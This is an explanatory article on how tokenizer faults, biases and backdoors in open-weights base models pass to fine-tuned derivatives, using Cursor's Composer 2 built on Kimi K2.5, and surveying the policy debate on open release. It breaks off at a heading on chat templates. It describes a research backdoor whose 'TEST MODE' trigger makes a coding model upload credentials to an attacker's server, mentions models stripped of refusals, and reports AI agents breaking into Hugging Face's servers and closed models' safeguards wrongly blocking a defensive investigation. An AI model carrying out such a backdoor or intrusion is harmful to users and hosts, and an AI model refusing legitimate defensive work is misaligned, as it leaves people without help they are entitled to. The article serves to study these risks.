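# How flaws in an open-weights base model pass to the models fine-tuned from it

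## What a derivative takes from its base model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its behavior depends almost wholly on its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A model released in this second way is usually called an open-weights model. A developer who trains such a model further, compresses it or combines it with another makes a derivative. The original model is the derivative's base model, whether or not its maker had already trained it to follow instructions.

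A developer who starts from published weights avoids the cost of training a model from scratch, but the new model may inherit the base model's faults. These faults are of three kinds: defects in the tokenizer, which splits text into units; dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as a political bias or a habit of refusing; and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone implanted on purpose. Researchers disagree about how far these faults spread and whether anyone can remove them once many copies exist.

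One well-documented derivative is Composer 2, a model that writes software. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, launched it in March 2026 without naming its base model. Users found that it was a modified Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a Cursor co-founder conceded that the omission was "a miss" (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Moonshot confirmed the connection in a public message and said Cursor had access to the model as part of an authorized commercial partnership (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

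### Weights, tokenizer and the stages of training

The weights are arranged in layers, each containing large tables of numbers called matrices. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by the layer's matrices and passes the result to the next layer. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers and about one trillion weights, and it uses about 32 billion of those weights to process any one unit of text. These figures come from Moonshot's description of the model, as reproduced in Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF*, the page for a compressed version.

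Before a model processes text, the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Kimi K2.5 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 entries. Each entry has its own row of 7,168 numbers in the model's first matrix, so that matrix contains more than 1.1 billion weights. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, the software picks one of the high-scoring entries, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. The vocabulary and the cutting rules are stored in a file separate from the weights. The maker fixes them before training starts, and training then adjusts the rows without changing the vocabulary.

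Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict each next token across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. *Work Agents* (2026), an overview of AI systems that carry out work tasks, divides later training into mid-training, which adds specialist knowledge and practice with long documents, and post-training, which shapes the model's behavior through demonstrations, rewards and feedback. The stages can overlap in their inputs and objectives.

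Post-training relies on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples. Instruction training usually starts this way, with requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Outside developers use the same two methods to adjust the same weights, so their fine-tuning is mathematically a continuation of the maker's training.

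### Full fine-tuning, from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

For any matrix in a derivative that keeps its base model's layout, one equation describes the relation between the two:

W_new = W_base + ΔW

W_base is the matrix as downloaded, and ΔW is the total change made by later training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The layer layout stays the same, and the tokenizer normally does too, because with a new vocabulary the rows of the embedding matrix would no longer match their tokens. Training starts from the base values, and a weight stays close to its base value if the new training doesn't push it away.

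Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5 and describes each step. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open-weights models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on factual knowledge about code, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's own code. DeepSeek V3.2 did better than Kimi on the second and third tests, but Cursor chose Kimi because its results were strong overall and it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The three tests measured ability and did not check for bias or hidden behavior.

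Cursor then continued pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the sequence length to 256,000 and finished with a short SFT phase on selected coding tasks. In the large-scale RL that followed, the model attempted each problem several times in a simulated Cursor session. This training updated all parameters based on the quality of the solutions, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. The report mentions no change to Kimi's tokenizer.

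Kimi K2.5 is itself a derivative. Moonshot made it by continuing to pretrain an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Composer 2's lineage, the chain of base models it descends from, therefore includes at least Kimi K2.5 and Kimi-K2-Base. Cursor also built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model, Kimi, accounted for about a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, the company attributes 85% of the computation to its own additional training and RL. These shares do not show how far the weights moved, let alone which behaviors changed, because every matrix started at Kimi's values however long the later training ran.

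Several research groups have argued that RL mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. If so, the derivative would inherit the base model's repertoire almost intact. Cursor reports evidence against this from its own model, whose average score and best score out of several attempts both rose during RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. However, the measurements cover only coding tasks, so they don't show what happened to Kimi's other abilities.

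### Adapters

Full fine-tuning of a very large model needs a great deal of memory, and every result is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that freezes the base weights and trains a small addition, an adapter. They write the change to a matrix as the product of two thin ones:

ΔW = BA

Suppose W_base is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so each has 65,536 numbers. The developer trains 131,072 numbers in all, about 0.8% as many as in the frozen matrix. For an input x, the layer computes W_base x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at first.

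As long as the adapter stays a separate file, the derivative contains an exact copy of its base. Hu and colleagues point out that this saves storage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, an adapter could take up 35 megabytes against 350 gigabytes for the full model, so a hundred customized versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A developer can also fold the adapter into the base by adding BA to W_base, which avoids extra computation when the model runs. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant, describes this folding as part of the original LoRA method. Because BA is as large as the base matrix, any of the matrix's 16.8 million entries may differ from the original after folding, although the 131,072 trained numbers still determine all the differences. The tokenizer and any matrices without an adapter stay identical to the base's.

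### Quantization, merging and distillation

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and in its simplest form it involves no new training. Cursor's report describes a four-bit format in which sixteen numbers share a scale and each number is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 becomes 2.34, is rounded to 2, and is read back as 0.02. Here ΔW is only the rounding error, which changes almost every weight a little and isn't aimed at any behavior.

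Unsloth's compressed Kimi K2.5 is a derivative of this sort. Unsloth recommends versions at two bits or more for good results, and these still need over 380 gigabytes of memory. Its page also lists no support for images, which Kimi K2.5 can read, so repackaging may remove an ability as well as reduce numerical precision. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026) is another quantized version. NVIDIA states on its page that the model is ready for commercial use and that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

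Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same layout, often by averaging them. (The word also covers folding an adapter into its base, a different operation.) If two models descend from one base, with changes ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, their average is

W_merged = W_base + ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base weights in full and halves the changes each developer made. Halving a change in the weights may not halve its effect on behavior, but averaging still treats a fault that both models inherited from the base differently from one that only one model picked up later.

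In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them or to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the student started from different weights, it contains none of the teacher's weights and may use a different tokenizer. The student can still learn a bias that affects the teacher's answers. If a hidden behavior never appears in the collected answers, the student has no examples of it to imitate directly.

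Cursor used distillation in Composer 2. To speed the model up, it added layers that predict several tokens ahead and trained them from scratch to match the main model's probabilities. These layers started with none of Kimi's weights, but they learned their predictions from a model derived from Kimi.

### Why a small change in weights may not be a small change in behavior

A derivative made with an adapter won't necessarily behave much like its base, even though the adapter trains under 1% as many numbers as the base matrix holds. Hu and colleagues matched full retraining of the model RoBERTa-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by training only 0.3 million numbers. Their adapted model averaged 87.2, compared with a published score of 86.4 for retraining all 125 million.

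A change that is small in size as well as in count can still have a large effect on particular inputs. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers can be scaled so that an input comes out about as long as it went in. A rank-one change to this matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. If the change is 1/64 the size of the matrix, or about 1.6%, it alters the output for a typical input by about 1.6%. (Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) But for an input that lines up exactly with the row, the difference is as large as the original output.

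A slight difference can grow in later steps, because each layer's output is the next layer's input and the last step selects a single token. When a refusal and a compliant answer are almost equally probable, a slight shift can change the first word, and every later word depends on the ones before it.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior more on some tasks than on others, and Composer 2 is an example. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, compared with 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 as reported by Moonshot and 65.1 in Cursor's own run. The individual RL updates were small. The differences between one training step and the next compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", for a model that would fill about a terabyte at one byte per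 weight. These differences add up over many steps, so the size of one does not give the total distance from Kimi. Even a large ΔW would not prove that a particular old behavior has gone, since the training may have moved the weights in ways that hardly affect it.

### The three kinds of flaw

A tokenizer defect lies partly in the vocabulary file and partly in the weights. The most common is the under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that almost never appeared in training. It can arise by accident when a maker builds the vocabulary from one body of text and trains the model on another. A string that was frequent in the first and rare in the second gets an entry and a row of weights, but the row never acquires useful values, and the model handles the token erratically. Errors in the surrounding software can look similar and are much easier to fix. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*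 (2026) recorded a wrong marker for images in the chat template, the text file that lays out a conversation before the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Moonshot replaced the marker without retraining anything.

Dispositions are spread across the weights rather than stored in a file or row of their own. They come from pretraining text, SFT examples or RL rewards. Some are deliberate, as when a developer trains a model to avoid a political subject, and others are accidental. During Composer 2's RL, Cursor noticed the model picking up unintended habits, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or falling back on the terminal as its only tool. Cursor watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them, but this depends on someone noticing the behavior first.

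A backdoor is also stored in the weights, but someone put it there deliberately, and it takes effect only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe how an attacker could build a backdoor into a coding model before supplying it to other developers. Their trigger is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". They trained models on 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example contained the comment, followed by a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The other had the same context without the comment, followed by the normal next step. Training on the examples without the comment keeps the backdoor hidden, because a developer who tests the model on code without the comment sees an ordinary coding assistant.

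## Three views of what open release does to a model's flaws

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can fix one of these faults for every customer at once by retraining the model and replacing the weights. A developer that has published the weights cannot replace the copies other people hold. Writers on AI policy draw different conclusions from this. Some argue that publication makes a model's flaws permanent and multiplies them through its derivatives. Others argue that it lets many more people find and repair the flaws. A third group thinks that who operates a model and what it can access matter most, so they would place the controls on deployment.

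The dispute intensified in July 2026 with reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weights models. Much of the writing that summer was about misuse, such as help with hacking or weapons. Its arguments about recall, inspection and hosting also apply to inherited flaws, though not always as strongly.

### Release makes flaws permanent and multiplies them

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the UK government coordinated with expert delegations from 30 countries, contains a standard statement of this view. Once the public can download a model, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the existing copies. The same passage lists "perpetuating model flaws and biases" among the risks of release, alongside malicious use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make open models resist harmful retraining,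 opens with this passage.

A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained that developers who publish a model's weights cannot revoke access to them or moderate how people use them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution.

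A base model's flaws spread to many other models because customizing a model costs far less than training one. Suppose fifty developers fine-tune the same faulty base model. Its maker can publish corrected base weights, but the fifty derivatives are still built on the old ones, and each developer has to repeat the fine-tuning or find another way to transfer the correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes open-weights models as spreading across borders and being hard for any single developer to control.

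In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weights models come with "no undo button". They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A derivative could therefore keep its base model's faults and lose some of its protections. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licenses can substitute for control, citing allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although Meta's license prohibited it.

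No one in the dispute denies that recalling every copy is impossible. The further claim that flaws multiply also requires them to survive whatever the makers of derivatives do. People who hold this view often stress how easily fine-tuning strips a model's safeguards, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals have been removed. This is a difficulty for their argument because a habit of refusing is a disposition, just as a bias is, and if fine-tuning can remove one, it might remove the other.

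One reply is that people remove safeguards deliberately but can't set out to remove a fault they haven't noticed. This would explain why a safeguard disappears and a hidden bias stays. It doesn't explain the accidental losses that Özcan and colleagues describe, in which training on something else weakened a disposition. So the ease of removing safeguards doesn't establish whether unwanted behaviors last.

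Most people who make this argument do not want to end open release. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that publishing weights lets a larger and more varied group find flaws, and that others can then offer repaired versions. It also notes that ChatGPT, a fully closed system, had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, so a flaw in a closed model can also reach many people quickly. Özcan and colleagues say that existing models need not be withdrawn. They propose a tiered system in which anyone could download most models, but only vetted researchers could access those that exceed a safety threshold.

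Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar position. In a post of July 27, 2026, he wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", yet he opposed banning them and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was his aim.

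### Publication lets more people find and repair flaws

Dozens of technology companies made the opposite case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026, which Microsoft published. The signatories start from open-source software, which anyone can read and change and which now supports most of the internet. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, they say, many teams can examine a model's behavior, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

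On this view, developers can train out a behavior they dislike in a published model without waiting for its maker, as some did when they retrained a Chinese model to remove its censorship. Others can then build on the corrected version, so fine-tuning spreads corrections as well as flaws.

The letter gained support quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, counted 25 companies at its launch. PPC Land reported 77 organizations three days later, and Microsoft put the total above 270 on August 3. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and publishes its own. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models will help customers control their AI costs, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Hugging Face signed, as did Unsloth, which compressed Kimi K2.5. But Google and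 OpenAI also joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes.

Supporters also point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to an open-weights model. With that model, it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to a company account that Lawfare quotes. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, no sensitive data had to leave the company. This is good evidence that defenders can use open models, but it doesn't show that outsiders find and fix flaws inside them, which is the claim relevant to whether fine-tuned models inherit those flaws.

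The comparison with open-source software also has a limit. A programmer can find the faulty line in source code, but weights are billions of numbers, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* judged that interpretability tools, which researchers use to explain how a model works internally, were not yet reliable for editing behavior. People usually look for a flaw by running the model and studying its answers, which they can also do to some extent with a closed model. With open weights, they can run more tests, without a provider's limits, and retrain the model, but they can't see where a behavior came from. James Landay, who leads Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, supports the instinct behind the letter but told the institute that with weights alone "you still can't see" what a model was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

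Amodei disputes the letter's claim about safeguards more directly. He thinks openness is at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker might produce a dangerous virus quickly while a defense takes years. This objection concerns misuse, so it applies less to a tokenizer defect or a bias, which can do harm without anyone exploiting it on purpose.

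The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This concession matters more for inheritance, because outsiders who repair a base model face the same difficulty. They can publish a better version, but they may not know who still uses the old one.

### What openness adds to the risk

A more careful defense of open release is based on how much risk openness adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, defines the marginal risk of an open model as the extent to which it increases risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. On this definition, showing that people can do harm with an open model proves little until someone also shows that they could not do it just as easily by other means.

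NTIA adopted the comparison for its 2024 report, with support from most of those who sent comments, including Meta and Microsoft. It counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater for powerful models with open weights than for similar models with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from less powerful models and from technologies other than AI.
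- It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

The comparison with closed models is the most useful view for inherited flaws. A political bias that open and closed models share equally is not a marginal risk of openness. The risk of a backdoor planted by the maker may even be an argument for open weights, because a closed provider could keep the backdoor in place indefinitely and outsiders would have fewer ways to look for it. Openness adds the most risk when an honest maker finds a flaw and wants to correct it everywhere.

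The outcome depends on how soon someone finds the fault and how many users never install the fix. In an invented example, 1,000 firms use a faulty model. If the model is closed, the provider finds the fault after 12 months and fixes it for everybody, so the total exposure is 12,000 firm-months. If the model is open, outsiders find the fault after 3 months and publish a fix, but 30% of the firms never install it. Exposure has reached 3,000 firm-months by then and grows by 300 each month afterwards, so it passes the closed model's total after month 33.

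In general, write T_closed and T_open for the months until someone finds the fault in each case, s for the share of users who never update, and t for the months since the repair. Open release leads to more exposure once

s × t > T_closed − T_open

In the example, open release would do better than closed release if all the firms replaced the model after two years, but it would never do better if outsiders took as long as a closed provider to find the fault. Supporters of open release therefore need evidence that outsiders find faults sooner, and critics need evidence that many users keep old versions for a long time.

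NTIA attached two warnings to its framework. The first is that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. The second is that the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release, when nobody can reverse the decision, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Critics may therefore be unable to produce the proof required by the marginal-risk argument in time.

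### Control belongs where a model runs

According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, not on who makes the model. Her argument may reassure American firms that worry about their data going to China, but it does not address flaws in the weights, which are present on any server that holds them.

The idea also applies to flaws if control over the server includes control over what the model can reach. The coding backdoor that Zhan and colleagues built makes a model issue a command to upload a file of credentials, and it would do so whether the server was American or Chinese. But the operator can make the upload fail by blocking the model from reading that file or from connecting to unknown addresses, even though the backdoor is still in the weights. This protection works even if nobody has discovered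 the backdoor or knows which base model it came from.

Such restrictions do much less about a disposition whose harm lies in the answer itself. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps data away from China, but the local copy still gives the Chinese government's account of subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. An operator could filter the answers, but only for slants they already know about.

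Governments can also act through the companies that host models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press), MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced, contrary to a common claim. To use such a model, people would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and those companies are subject to US law. Determined users might still find a copy, but a ban would make the model unattractive to ordinary businesses. According to Lawfare, the US government has considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

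The cost of running large models supports MacCarthy's point. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that access, which includes the hardware, skills and software people need to use a model, determines outcomes more than release does. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 or more, not counting servers. Few people have that equipment, so many users of a large model depend on a host that a government can identify. Solaiman, the lead author, works at Hugging Face, which later signed the July letter.

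Small derivatives are much harder to control this way. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer, and they accept that locally run models are difficult or impossible to monitor. In *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, written for the Atlantic Council, Ferrari (2026) expects laptops that can run models of roughly 120 billion weights to go on sale in the fall of 2026. He describes a laptop model as the end of a chain, distilled from a flagship, quantized by a platform and sometimes fine-tuned by a vendor, and says "no one tracks that descent". He argues that the catalogs where developers get these models could serve as control points if their operators had to disclose each model's lineage.

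A host also has to look for faults before it can control them. Just Security's article quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that models Microsoft does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risk. As a remedy, the article proposes government testing standards aimed mainly at cloud providers, coding platforms and other software vendors.

These writers accept parts of the other two views. MacCarthy admits that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and he wants both safety reviews before release and controls on hosts. Just Security's article accepts that a ban cannot recall downloaded weights, and that being able to inspect and fine-tune open weights gives users real protection.

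### Five questions on which the views part

Each view relies on claims about what happens to models after release, and these can be tested. They come down to five questions.

- Do flaws survive when someone fine-tunes, compresses or merges a model? The case for permanence needs a high retention probability, meaning the chance that a derivative still has its base model's flaw. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Jain and colleagues (2023) write that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" and rarely alters the capabilities underneath. That favors survival, but a capability differs from a bias or a faulty token, and the answer may vary with the kind of flaw.
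- How far do derivatives spread? A flaw in a thousand derivatives that nobody runs does less harm than a flaw in one popular product. The number of copies and the access they have also determine whether controls on a few large hosts would cover most use.
- Can anyone trace a derivative to its base model? When someone reports a fault in a base model, firms can act on the report only if they know they are using a descendant, which Composer 2's users had to work out for themselves.
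- Can anyone withdraw or repair a flawed model after release? Nobody can recall every copy, but takedowns and bans may still remove most of the use, and a published repair may reach most users. In the invented example above, the result depended on the 30% of firms that never updated.
- Do models with a common ancestor fail at the same time? The July letter's signatories warn of single points of failure among closed models, but if hundreds of products descend from one open model, that model may be a single point of failure too. Independent faults would affect different products on different days, whereas a shared one could affect all of them on the same input.

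## Tokenizer faults and why fine-tuning leaves them in place

Most model makers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary even if they hardly ever occur on their own. For example, the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains "TheNitrome", a leftover from the longer entry "TheNitromeFan".

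The sample used to build a tokenizer is usually smaller than the model's training text, so a few odd documents can shape the vocabulary. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, has several vocabulary entries from a single document showing how long a Java variable name can be. If such strings are rare in the training text, their entries become under-trained tokens.

### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

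Rumbelow and Watkins came across this fault by accident in early 2023. As they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they were grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The same strange strings kept appearing near the centers of the clusters. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT-3 could not repeat. According to posts collected in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" instead.

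*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit username, and others, such as "quickShip", to the code of an online shop. Rumbelow and Watkins reported that many of the strings also made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting that should give the same answer every time.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic search for these tokens. The output matrix, which scores each possible next token, has one row per vocabulary entry, like the input matrix. Some models use a single matrix for both purposes (tied embeddings).

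For models with separate matrices, Land and Bartolo measured the length of each input row, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Many makers train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A token that never appears gets no other update, so its row shrinks toward zero. For tied embeddings, they averaged the rows of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, and compared every row e_i with that average, u_ref:

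C_i = 1 − (e_i · u_ref) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

C_i is 0 when a row points in the same direction as the average unused row and 1 when the two are perpendicular, so a low value is suspicious.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. If a token's probability stayed below 1% in every prompt, they counted it as confirmed. To check how much the 2% cutoff missed, they ran the prompts on almost the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. This confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2%.

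Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. The counts for some of the models were:

| Model | Vocabulary size | Confirmed / tested | Source of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | Its own |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | GPT-2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | Built from the model's own training data |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | GPT-NeoX |
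| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | OpenAI's cl100k, extended |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,047 / 2,968 | OpenAI's cl100k, extended |

GPT-J and OLMo use other models' vocabularies but were trained from scratch, so they are not derivatives of those models. They have many more faulty tokens than those models, probably because their training text was less like the text used to build the vocabulary. A tokenizer file can therefore pass on the conditions for this fault even when no weights are copied.

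Later work found similar faults in newer models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of the three tasks on 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens, including 16,884 that it failed to repeat. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo had confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Tang and colleagues counted any wrong repetition anywhere in the vocabulary, so their totals include tokens that a model has learned imperfectly as well as those it has hardly seen.

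The open-weights gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found that about 936 of these (0.5%) have embeddings with very small norms and probably never occurred in training. They are reserved special tokens and certain single bytes. Ordinary text rarely if ever produces them, so most should do little harm.

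Some offensive or bizarre vocabulary entries may have appeared too often in the training data, rather than too rarely. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that groups of ethically concerning words in Qwen2.5-1.5B leave a strong pattern in the output matrix, which suggests this kind of overexposure.

### Why fine-tuning does not reach the faulty rows

Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error, L, on the training examples. For the input row e_i of token i, the gradient is a sum over the places where the token occurs:

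∂L/∂e_i = Σ (gradient arriving at each position that holds token i)

If the fine-tuning data does not contain the token, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. The row does not change, however many times the developer goes through the data.

The output matrix works differently, because the model computes a score for every entry at every step. Let h be the list of numbers that comes out of the last layer, u_i the output row of token i, and p_i the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is

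∂L/∂u_i = (p_i − 1)h if token i is the correct next token, and p_i h if it is not.

A token that is absent from the fine-tuning data is never the correct one, so its row in the output matrix only gets gradients that make the token less likely. These gradients are also tiny. If the absent token has a probability of 0.00000001 and the correct token has a probability of 0.5, the absent token's gradient is 50 million times smaller than the correct token's. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales gradients and may move the row further than this ratio suggests, but still in the wrong direction. RL does not help much either, because the model almost never produces such a token and so gets no reward for using it correctly.

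Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on 20,000 customer-service conversations of 250 tokens each. The set contains 5 million tokens, but most are repeats of common words. If 25,000 different vocabulary entries appear at least once, 223,320 of the 248,320 input rows, or 90%, get no gradient. Suppose also that the data includes 500 of the 16,884 entries that the model could not repeat. The other 16,384, or 97%, keep the base model's input rows.

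Fine-tuning sets do contain some faulty tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) found that tokens Llama 2 13B Chat handled badly made up 4.88% of the text in Alpaca-52k, a popular set of instructions and answers. However, the paper counted a token as faulty if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length, so its list includes ordinary words such as the German "wurden". Frequent tokens like these get plenty of gradient during fine-tuning, but rare ones may get none.

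Three common training choices change the details:

- Weight decay can shrink a row even when its gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a row loses about 0.1% of its length over 1,000 steps. This does not teach the model what the token means.
- With tied embeddings, the output gradient also changes the row that the model uses for input. The row moves, but only because the model is learning not to produce the token.
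- Many adapters leave the embeddings frozen, so even the rows of tokens that do appear in the data stay the same. The adapter can still learn to compensate in later layers.

In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) deliberately used an adapter this way. They listed a model's faulty tokens, wrote questions and correct answers containing them, and trained a small adapter that switches on only when one of the tokens appears. It repaired an average of 86.88% of the faulty tokens. Tang and colleagues averaged 70.73% when they ran the method on their own ten models. Fine-tuning can therefore repair most of these faults, but the developer first has to find the tokens and put them in the training data.

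### Tests on derivatives

The argument about gradients concerns the rows, but a model's behavior also depends on its other layers, which fine-tuning does change, so a derivative may respond to a faulty token with a different mistake. In an informal example from the 2023 posts on favorite tokens, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 often produced "distribute" or "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Among the related instruction-following models, text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" and text-davinci-002 "disperse". One of the posts used such answers to match instruction-tuned models with their base models.

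Rakuten 7B is a more useful case because its developer did much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Rakuten started from a Mistral model, added 16,000 entries for Japanese to its vocabulary and continued pretraining. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 under-trained tokens in Rakuten 7B, including a character with no assigned meaning and the Italian fragment "febbra". They confirmed the same two tokens in Mistral 7B v0.3. They also found that Mistral's closed "medium" model, which a leak suggested might derive from Llama 2 70B, could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2.

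The overlap is smaller when the definition of a fault is broader. Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat with Vicuna-13B, which another group had fine-tuned from a Llama model. They found 955 faulty tokens in common and reported a similarity of 41.76%. This is not a retention probability, because neither model is the base of the other. The partial overlap does suggest that training can change how well a model spells or counts the letters of tokens it has seen. Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens are more severe cases, and the Rakuten result suggests that these survive further training. But a few shared examples are not enough to estimate a rate, and neither study compared a base model's full list of faulty tokens with that of its own derivative.

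### Faults in the chat template

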